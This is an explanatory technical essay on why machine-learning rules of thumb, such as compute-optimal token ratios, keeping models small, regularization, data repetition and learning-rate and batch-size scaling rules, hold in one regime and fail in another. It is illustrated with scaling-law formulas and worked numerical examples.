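# Why machine learning heuristics that work in one regime fail in another, and how this can stall progress

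## Rules of thumb, regimes and distribution shift

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from a programmer's instructions. Building such a program requires many decisions that no theory settles, such as how large to make it and how quickly to adjust it. Researchers make most of these decisions using heuristics. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is a rule that people follow because it has worked, without proof of the range in which it holds. Two familiar heuristics are to keep a model small when data are scarce and to pick whichever method won in a small experiment. Both worked where researchers first tested them but have failed elsewhere. Until someone checks whether a rule still holds, researchers keep following it and may never try approaches that would have worked.

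Cost is a large part of why the habit persists. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a large language model (a program that learns to predict text one piece at a time) is usually affordable to train only once at full size. Nobody can therefore try the alternatives at that size. They trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and data, but even they took the remaining settings from earlier work and from what they call "experimental heuristics". Their result itself became a rule of thumb, which is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule and notes that the ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A team that expects heavy use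 of the finished model has reason to train a smaller one for much longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Trained models also come to rely on rules of thumb, usually called shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in a model's training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were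 smaller. A network can't determine from the pictures alone which of these rules people had in mind.

People trust a researcher's heuristic or a model's shortcut because it fits the cases at hand, but other rules fit those cases too and would give different answers elsewhere. A researcher can write down a heuristic such as "20 tokens per parameter" and argue about its limits, but a shortcut is spread across the model's parameters, and people can detect it only by building a test on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree.

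### Training, loss and regimes

A model is a mathematical function whose output depends on its parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training starts from random parameters. At each of many steps, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates the loss (the error that training minimizes), works out which change in each parameter would lower it, and moves every parameter a little in that direction. The batch size is the number of examples or tokens that each step averages over, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. Both are hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose in advance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the adjustment. Training a model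 with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP).

Researchers want low loss on data the model has not seen, so they divide their data. They use the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to help choose between hyperparameters or methods, and the test set, left untouched until the end, to estimate performance on new cases. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, writes the test loss as the training loss plus the gap between the two. A large model that goes over a small dataset many times can bring the training loss close to zero, so almost all of its test loss comes from the gap (overfitting). A language model trained on each text only once has almost no gap, so its test loss is mostly training loss.

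These two situations are different regimes. A regime is a range of model size, data, compute, optimization or task within which the same constraint limits performance. The standard scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, makes the idea exact. Hoffmann and colleagues write it as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where L is the final loss. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the shortfall of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters. The third is the further shortfall from stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample of D tokens. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to measured runs.

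Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from a published plot. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Some of these estimates are imprecise (B has a standard error of 1,293), but they are good enough for an illustration. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 nats, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 8%, averaged geometrically.

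If the data stay at 20 billion tokens while the model grows, the predicted loss is 2.333 at 10 billion parameters and 2.245 at 100 billion. No model of any size gets below 2.173, the sum of E and the data term. At 1 billion parameters, ten times more parameters or ten times more data would each lower the loss by about 0.20. At 100 billion parameters, ten times more data would still lower it by 0.20, but ten times more parameters would lower it by only 0.04. "Make the model larger" went from good advice to poor advice with the same data and method, because data had become the main constraint. Kaplan and colleagues likewise state that their power laws for model size, data and compute each hold only while neither of the other two is the bottleneck.

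The formula also has a limited range, and this example, with 100 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, falls outside it. Its ratio is 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with ratios below 0.4 from their fit because losses in that group ran up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured the formula's error on two grids of 404 and 134 training runs. The error averaged less than 1% in the interior of each grid but grew to several percent in the corners, where model size and data were most out of proportion. They attribute this to the formula adding separate terms for model size and data, which makes the benefit of more data independent of model size, whereas the two interact in the measured losses. Raising the sum of both terms to a fitted power k cut the error on the largest held-out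 runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other.

### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from, or passed its tests on, and the data it meets later. The definition uses probabilities. Let X be the input, Y the label (the correct answer), and P(X, Y) the joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every pair of input and label. It factors in two ways:

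$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Here P(Y | X) is the distribution of labels for a given input, and it can spread probability over several labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) stresses this because real labels contain noise and depend on things the input leaves out. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

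In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Suppose someone fits a line that predicts height from age, using children between five and ten, and then applies it to adults. The typical height at each age has not changed, but the line is now being used on ages outside the data it was fitted to. It fits the children well, but predicts that a thirty-year-old will be about two and a half metres tall.

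Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y). In a flu epidemic, a larger share of patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have both fever and a cough. If 5% of all patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has a 30% chance of having it. If 40% have flu, the chance is 84%. A model that learned the 30% figure in the summer would therefore give far too low an estimate in the winter. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which uses the name prior probability shift, calls the difference from covariate shift subtle. In the flu example, P(Y | X) changed, whereas under covariate shift it would have stayed the same.

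Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, someone who has just found a job still receives the same job advertisements but now considers them junk. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes this as perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a model tries to estimate. Real changes seldom fit just one type of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) records the criticism that assuming covariate or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine the two.

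### A larger scale as new territory

Applying a rule that worked on small models to a large one is much like extending the line through the children's heights. We can treat each training run as a data point, with its settings as the input and its final loss as the output. Scaling up is then a covariate shift, because the inputs change while the true relation between settings and loss stays the same, just as the relation between age and height stays the same when a child turns fifteen. A simple curve that fits the small runs may not follow that relation as far as the large ones.

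The comparison with distribution shift fails because scaling up changes the model itself. Under distribution shift, a fixed model receives new data, whereas an experimenter who scales up builds a different model and may train and test it on exactly the same text as before. A monitor that compared new data with old would then detect no change. The experimenter also chooses when to scale up and can do so through runs of intermediate size, while a shift in the data can arrive without warning. Fresh examples help a model whose inputs have shifted, but they do not fix a learning-rate rule that suited a smaller network.

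A scaling trend can hold even when the data shifts. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on other text, including books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in step with the loss on the original kind of text as the models improved. Conversely, a choice that was right at one scale can be wrong at another, even when the data is identical.

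### Two methods that change places

Take two training methods, and let C be the compute of a run as a multiple of the smallest run in the experiment. Suppose the reducible loss (the part above E) is

$$\text{method A: } 1.0 \times C^{-0.05} \qquad \text{method B: } 1.2 \times C^{-0.06}$$

The letters A and B are labels, unrelated to the constants in the scaling law. Method A starts with the lower loss, but method B improves slightly faster. Their losses are equal when C^0.01 = 1.2, or at C = 1.2^100, which is about 8 × 10^7. This scale, where the better method becomes the worse one, is called their crossover.

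| Compute C | Method A | Method B | A's loss relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 17% lower |
| 10^3 | 0.708 | 0.793 | 11% lower |
| 10^6 | 0.501 | 0.524 | 4% lower |
| 8.3 × 10^7 | 0.402 | 0.402 | equal |
| 10^10 | 0.316 | 0.301 | 5% higher |

If parameters and data grow at the same rate, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at 1 billion parameters then uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. A team that scales from 4 million parameters to 1 billion still finds method A ahead by 7%, because the two methods' curves don't meet until about 36 billion. Every comparison within the team's budget favours A, so A's advantage looks robust.

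B looks even worse when the gap is measured in compute. At C = 1, it needs 21 times as much compute to match A's loss, because the exponents are so small that closing even a modest gap in loss takes far more compute. A large trial of a method that appears to waste 95% of its compute would be hard to justify. Beyond the crossover, A is the method that needs more compute. At C = 10^10, where the two differ by 5% in reducible loss, A needs 2.6 times as much compute as B.

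The exponents are plausible. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.050 for loss against compute, without subtracting a floor from the loss. The refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues implies about 0.18 for the reducible part, the loss above the floor. The crossover depends only on the ratio of the constants and the difference between the exponents, so exponents of 0.17 and 0.18 would give the same crossover.

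The key question is whether real methods differ in their exponents. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions to the conventional view that changing a model's architecture generally affects only the constant. If that view always held, B's loss would stay 20% above A's and the small experiment would pick the right method. But in the paper's experiments, a model that gains layers during training matched a standard one with 1.55 times less compute at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21. The paper projects 2.7 times less at 10^25 FLOP, which is far beyond any run it trained. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) likewise finds that gains in the exponent look modest at first and compound as budgets grow. Xiao has observed the ranking of training recipes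 reverse with scale, and calls this "scaling law crossover".

A careful team would fit both curves and calculate the crossover in advance. The curves differ measurably, since over the first thousandfold increase in compute, A's reducible loss falls by 29% and B's by 34%. But a small error in the gap between the exponents moves the calculated crossover by orders of magnitude. If the gap is 0.015 instead of 0.010, the curves cross at 2 × 10^5, and if it is 0.005, they cross at 7 × 10^15. The team also can't observe reducible loss directly, so it has to estimate E along with the other parameters. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of small runs, the fits agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of E varied so much from sample to sample.

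## Limiting model size and regularizing to avoid overfitting

One of the oldest heuristics in machine learning is to keep a model small relative to its data, so that it can't memorize chance patterns in the sample. If the model has to be large, the advice is to regularize it, which means taking any measure that discourages it from fitting those patterns.

The classical argument divides a model's expected error on new cases into parts. Suppose someone trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of those models' predictions. Variance is the scatter of the predictions around that average. For squared error,

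$$\text{expected test error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

where the noise is the part of the label that no model could predict. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has high bias, because no sample can make it bend. A tenth-degree polynomial through eleven points can follow almost any curve, but moving one point swings the whole line, so its variance is high.

On this view, adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve and the best model is at its lowest point. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, cite a standard textbook's corollary that a model with no errors on its training data has overfitted and will usually do badly on new cases. The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that holds at every model size, but the U shape also depends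 on the assumption that variance keeps rising as the model grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies that assumption as the error.

### Least squares with more features than examples

The assumption fails even in ordinary linear regression. Suppose a label is a weighted sum of many input features plus noise, and each feature is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A researcher has n examples and fits weights for p of the features, picked at random. When p is less than n, no set of weights can match every label, so the researcher chooses the weights that minimize the squared error. At p = n, called the interpolation threshold, exactly one set of weights reproduces all the labels. Above the threshold, infinitely many sets do, and the standard choice is the least-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights.

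Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error. Let s² be the variance of everything the p chosen features can't explain, namely the noise plus the contribution of the features left out. The variance term is then

$$s^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\; (p \le n-2) \qquad\qquad s^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\; (p \ge n+2)$$

and it is infinite in between. Above the threshold there is also a bias term, which equals the signal carried by the chosen features multiplied by 1 − n/p. With n = 100, the formulas give:

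| Features p | Variance term | Share of the signal lost to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 s² | none |
| 95 | 24 s² | none |
| 105 | 25 s² | 5% |
| 200 | 1.0 s² | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 s² | 90% |

The case of a single training example explains the peak. If its only feature has the value 0.01, a label error of 1 shifts the fitted weight by 100, which ruins later predictions. With ten features, the least-norm fit spreads the same error over all ten weights. The squared length of the shift is then 1 divided by the sum of ten squared feature values, which averages 1/8, matching the formula for n = 1 and p = 10. With many examples and p close to n, there is almost always some combination of examples whose feature values nearly cancel while their label errors do not, and fitting those errors takes enormous weights. Extra features make such near-cancellations rare, so *Surprises in High-Dimensional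 Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) describes the least-norm fit as becoming, in a sense, more regularized as p grows. But extra features also introduce bias, because a hundred examples determine the weights in only a hundred directions, and the least-norm fit puts zero in all the others.

Limiting a model's size is good advice for a researcher who can tell which features matter, but not for one who has to choose blindly among many weak ones. Belkin, Hsu and Xu plot a case with 40 examples, 100 features, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. Their formula gives an expected error of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20 random ones, about 26 with 38, and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model has the lowest error of these. But if the squared weights fall off as 1/j² and the researcher can add features in order of importance, 14 features give an error of 0.12, while all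 100 still give 0.67.

The growing bias is peculiar to this simple model. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) analyses regression on random nonlinear features, where bias and variance both peak at the threshold and fall beyond it.

### Double descent in neural networks

Belkin and colleagues found the same curve in practical models and named it double descent. They trained classifiers on 10,000 handwritten digits, using random nonlinear features and adjusting only the weights on them. Test error followed the U below 10,000 features and peaked at 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell below the bottom of the U, and the size of the weights also fell. For two-layer neural networks trained on 4,000 digits, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), one for each pair of example and class. Random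 forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon to work by Manfred Opper, three decades before it was named. Belkin and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed it because classical statistics mostly studied small, fixed sets of features and almost always regularized richer models. Regularization flattens the peak and can prevent a perfect fit. If they are right, people who followed the heuristic rarely ran the experiment that would have shown its limit.

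In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on modern networks. In one experiment, they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at many widths for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), with 15% of the training images deliberately mislabeled. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the network could just fit the training set, and fell again up to the standard width. They saw similar peaks in other image networks and in small translation models. Label noise made the peak sharper. Without it, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), but still peaked on the hundred-class version.

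In "Deep Double Descent," Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches close to zero training error. Test performance can suffer when that number is near the number of examples available. Since longer training raises effective model complexity, a large network can pass through this range during a single run, so that its test error falls, rises and falls again. More data can also hurt, by moving a model that was safely past this range back into it. Some of their translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. They concede that they have no principled way to specify how close to zero the training error must be, or how wide the range is.

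Double descent contradicted a textbook claim more than it changed engineering practice. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that practitioners already believed larger networks were better. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the peak in test error is not expected when training stops early and generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. It also questions parameter count as a measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports this doubt with a different measure, the effective number of parameters a trained network uses on test data, which decreases as the network grows past the interpolation threshold.

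A large network can still be small relative to its dataset. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has about a million examples in a thousand classes, and Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need around a billion parameters to fit it perfectly. Many networks in use had fewer, which left them on the classical side of the threshold, where regularization should help.

### When the model sees most data once

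Regularization does help there. Xiao trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet with and without L2 regularization, which adds to the loss a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4% and lowered training accuracy from about 85.6% to 80.7%. The gap between the two, which regularizers are meant to reduce, shrank from 15 points to 4.

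Xiao then trained four language models of 151 million parameters, with different combinations of L2 and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, without adding a term to the loss. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty. But the optimizers used for language models rescale each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent size, which changes the effect of an L2 penalty but not of "decoupled" weight decay.

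Without L2 regularization or weight decay, the model finished at a test loss of 2.980. L2 alone gave 2.975, and both together gave 2.983, differences too small to show that L2 helped. Weight decay alone gave 2.952. Training and test loss stayed close throughout all four runs, so the model was not overfitting. Weight decay must therefore have helped the model fit its training text, and Xiao concludes that it does not act as a conventional regularizer here.

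This is a third regime, far to the left of the threshold, where variance matters little. In the least-squares formula, which is a rough guide here, the variance term is only about 5% of s² with twenty examples per feature. A team that kept its language model small for fear of overfitting would be accepting a higher training loss to guard against an error it didn't have. L2 had already dropped out of use by the time of Xiao's test, and GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 all did without it. The test's results agree with that practice, but they are thin evidence for so broad a conclusion, since they come from one model size and Xiao calls the experiments preliminary. The same doubt applies to small batches and large learning rates, which are also valued partly for curbing overfitting.

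### When fresh text runs out

Overfitting disappeared from language modelling because text was plentiful, but text is becoming scarcer relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining (the initial training on general text) grows fourfold each year. The obvious response is to train on the same text more than once.

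Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what that costs. At 8.7 billion parameters, four epochs on 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than one epoch on 178 billion. They summarize the results by replacing the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number,

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

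where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. "Four epochs are nearly free" has since become a heuristic in its own right. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) repeats it with the proviso that it was measured on particular models and data.

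The formula can't represent overfitting, because D' never falls as R grows. But Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in runs with 44 epochs, and suggested that suitable regularization could prevent this. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

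They priced repetition directly, by asking how many fresh tokens would have produced the same loss. A token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fall, on average, to half the value of fresh ones was

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

with D counting repeats. That is about five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. So the four-epoch rule is too cautious for small models on long runs. It can also be too generous. With the corpus held fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When the corpus grew along with the model, the best number barely moved. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition, and much of the disagreement comes down to which quantity each study held fixed. The order of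 the text matters too: repeating one chunk several times before moving to the next did far more damage than cycling through the whole corpus.

None of these numbers applies to fine-tuning, the later training on a small set of chosen examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of updates, training for many epochs on a few worked solutions could work better than training for one epoch on many.

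### How much regularization repeated text needs

Kim and colleagues studied an extreme shortage of data, training language models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Under the usual settings, the loss rose with too many epochs or too many parameters. Consistent with the classical warning against large models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each.

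It held only for the usual weight decay of 0.1, a value that many teams had copied from GPT-3. When Kim and colleagues tuned the decay as well, the best value was 0.8 at 150 million parameters, 1.6 at 300 million, and 3.2 at both 600 million and 1.4 billion, with 16 epochs for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger. In the usual implementation, a decay of 3.2 at their learning rate of 0.001 shrinks every parameter by up to 0.32% per step, against 0.01% for the copied value. With these settings, loss fell steadily with size, close to

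$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where N is in billions of parameters. The 3.43 is an extrapolation from four model sizes, though it moved by no more than 0.02 when they changed the random seed. The pattern agrees with theory for linear regression, in which tuning the regularization at each size removes the double-descent peak. Limiting size and regularizing thus turn out to be substitutes, and a team that does enough of one can stop doing the other.

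Strong decay is harmful when text is fresh, which makes it a good example of a method with a crossover. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters, and added a penalty for repetition to the ordinary scaling law. In its simplest form the penalty is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

so it grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per distinct token. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70% but raised the loss of every single-epoch run. For a corpus of 250 million tokens, their fit put the crossover at 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. They then trained the configurations that the fit predicted to be best. At 10^19 FLOP, strong decay reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 20.3, against 23.1 for the standard setting. Small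 trials on fresh text would have rejected the better setting.

Lovelace and colleagues also disagree with Muennighoff and colleagues about how to spend extra compute once the amount of text is fixed. They recommend larger models and fewer epochs, between 2 and 6 in the configurations they tested. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, their choice of 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7, while the older formula's choice of 950 million parameters and 7 epochs reached 19.3. They trace the older advice to the constants for single-epoch training, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from another team's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch results. Refitting them raised that to 99%, and the two analyses then agreed.

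The best model size for a given corpus remains unsettled. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and their fit for 500 million distinct tokens predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues still saw improvement at more than ten times that size with the same amount of text. The two teams used different text and training settings, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that settings alone could change the best size substantially.

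Averaging several models reduces variance more directly. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a 300-million-parameter model, varying only the random starting point and data order, then averaged the copies' scores for each possible next token. Three copies already achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 they projected for a single model of unlimited size, and they projected 3.34 for unlimited copies. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that averaging reduces the damage from late training and delays the best stopping point. When Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings for a large group of models instead of a single one, the projected loss fell to 3.27. The best members had trained for more epochs with less weight decay, so each was more overfit than the best single model.

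## Carrying learning rates and batch sizes to larger runs

Like the best weight decay, the best learning rate changes from run to run. It depends on the batch size, the model's width (the number of units in each layer) and the length of training. Since teams can't search for it at full size, they tune it on small runs and use a rule to convert the result. A wrong rule is easy to miss because the large run often still trains, only worse than it should.

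### The linear rule

Large batches save time because many processors can work in parallel to compute each step's gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, averaged over the batch. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 29 hours with 8 processors and batches of 256 images. With 256 processors and batches of 8,192 images, they trained it to about the same accuracy in one hour. They used the linear scaling rule, multiplying the learning rate by k when the batch was k times larger.

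The argument for the rule compares k small steps with one large one. Let g_j(w) be the average gradient on the j-th small batch when the parameters are w. With learning rate η, k small steps move the parameters by the amount on the left. One step on all k batches together, with learning rate η′, moves them by the amount on the right:

$$-\eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(w_j) \qquad\qquad -\frac{\eta'}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(w_0)$$

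Each small step evaluates its gradient at a new point, while the large step evaluates all its gradients at the starting point. If the gradients barely change along the way, the two sums are nearly equal, and the movements nearly match when η′ = kη.

Goyal and colleagues call this a strong assumption and point out that it fails early in training, when the network changes quickly. With batches of 8,192 and the full rate from the first step, the error was 24.84%, against 23.60% for batches of 256. Raising the rate gradually over the first five epochs, called warmup, lowered the error to 23.74%. Alex Krizhevsky had earlier justified multiplying the rate by √k instead, because averaging k times as many examples divides the noise in the gradient by √k. Multiplying by √k gave an error of 26.22%, and leaving the rate unchanged gave 41.67%.

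The assumption also fails when k is too large. Goyal and colleagues found by experiment that the error stayed level for batches from 64 to 8,192 images and then began to rise, and that training diverged beyond 65,536.

### The gradient noise scale

A year later, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived where such a limit should lie. Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all possible data, H the curvature of the loss, and Σ the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. A step of size ε along the gradient of a batch of B examples changes the loss, on average, by

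$$-\varepsilon\,|G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\left(G^{T}HG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The first term is the progress. The second is the cost of overshooting, part of which comes from noise and shrinks as the batch grows. The step size that minimizes the sum is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{best}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B} \qquad\text{with}\qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{T}HG}$$

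where ε_max is the best step for a gradient without noise, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. When B is far below B_noise, the best rate is nearly proportional to B, which is the linear rule. When B is far above it, the best rate hardly changes.

Suppose the noise scale is 1 million tokens, and a team that has tuned its rate at a batch of 100,000 tokens applies the linear rule. As fractions of ε_max, the rates are:

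| Batch size (tokens) | Best rate | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 200,000 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 million | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| 4 million | 0.80 | 3.64 |

Doubling the batch from 100,000 tokens raises the best learning rate 1.83 times, close to the doubling that the linear rule predicts, but doubling it from 2 million raises the best rate only 1.2 times. A step more than twice the best length increases the expected loss. Under the linear rule, the step reaches twice the best length when the batch equals B_noise plus twice the starting batch, which is 1.2 million tokens when starting from 100,000. A team could therefore confirm the rule at 200,000 tokens, find that it still works adequately at 500,000, and have the run fail at 2 million.

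The noise scale also limits how much a larger batch is worth. To reach a given loss, the number of steps and the number of examples are approximately

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right) \qquad\qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

where B_crit, the critical batch size, should be close to the noise scale. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At four times that size, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps but five times the minimum examples.

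McCandlish and colleagues admit that the derivation makes many unfounded assumptions, and it covers only the next training step. Even so, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude across very different tasks. The critical size ranged from 20 images for a small image-compressing network to over 10 million observations for a program that plays the video game Dota 2. For ImageNet they measured about 15,000 images, which is consistent with the limit Goyal and colleagues had hit. The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during a run, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays about the same. A batch that is wastefully large at the start can therefore be too small by the end. At equal loss, the critical size hardly depended on model size.

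For several years, researchers working on ImageNet and Atari games used much smaller batches than they needed to. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that this happened because large batches often work only with warmup or an unusual learning rate schedule, so someone who tries a large batch without these adjustments sees it fail and concludes that small batches are better.

The critical batch size also has limits. The formula relating steps to examples assumes a well-tuned learning rate for each batch size, but many recent language models keep the rate constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters at a constant rate and found that the loss curves for different batch sizes cross. The smaller batch needed less data to reach a high loss, as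 the formula predicts, but more data to reach a low one. They conclude that the critical batch size does not apply to this phase. However, they used a single learning rate for batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At a rate that suits a large batch, a small one stops improving early because its steps are too noisy, so the untuned rate may explain the crossing as much as the schedule does. Either way, a team that used the first part of such a run to choose its batch size would choose one that is too small.

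### Adam and the square root

These derivations assume plain gradient descent, but Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each gradient by its recent root-mean-square size. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) explains how this changes the rule. When batches are small, the gradient is mostly noise, and making the batch k times larger reduces that noise by a factor of √k. Adam then divides by a number √k times smaller, which raises the effective learning rate by √k. The researcher therefore has to raise the learning rate by only another √k to reach the factor of k in the linear rule. Across 16 video games, the square-root adjustment kept results much more consistent between batch sizes than the linear one.

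*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives the square-root rule differently. It approximates the optimizer's path with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous random process, and works out which settings leave that equation unchanged when the batch grows. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the result to AdamW by multiplying the weight decay by √k too. It finds that learning rates don't transfer between batch sizes without this adjustment. The square-root rule had done badly in comparisons on ImageNet, but it became standard advice once the optimizer changed.

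This argument also needs noise to dominate. For Adam, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best rate grew as a power of the batch size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task, and then levelled off. Zhou and colleagues cite a later formula, by Li and colleagues, in which the best rate for Adam actually falls once the batch exceeds the noise scale:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{B_{\text{noise}}/B} + \sqrt{B/B_{\text{noise}}}\right)}$$

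If the noise scale is 1 million tokens, doubling the batch size from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens raises this learning rate by 30%, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million lowers the rate by 15%.

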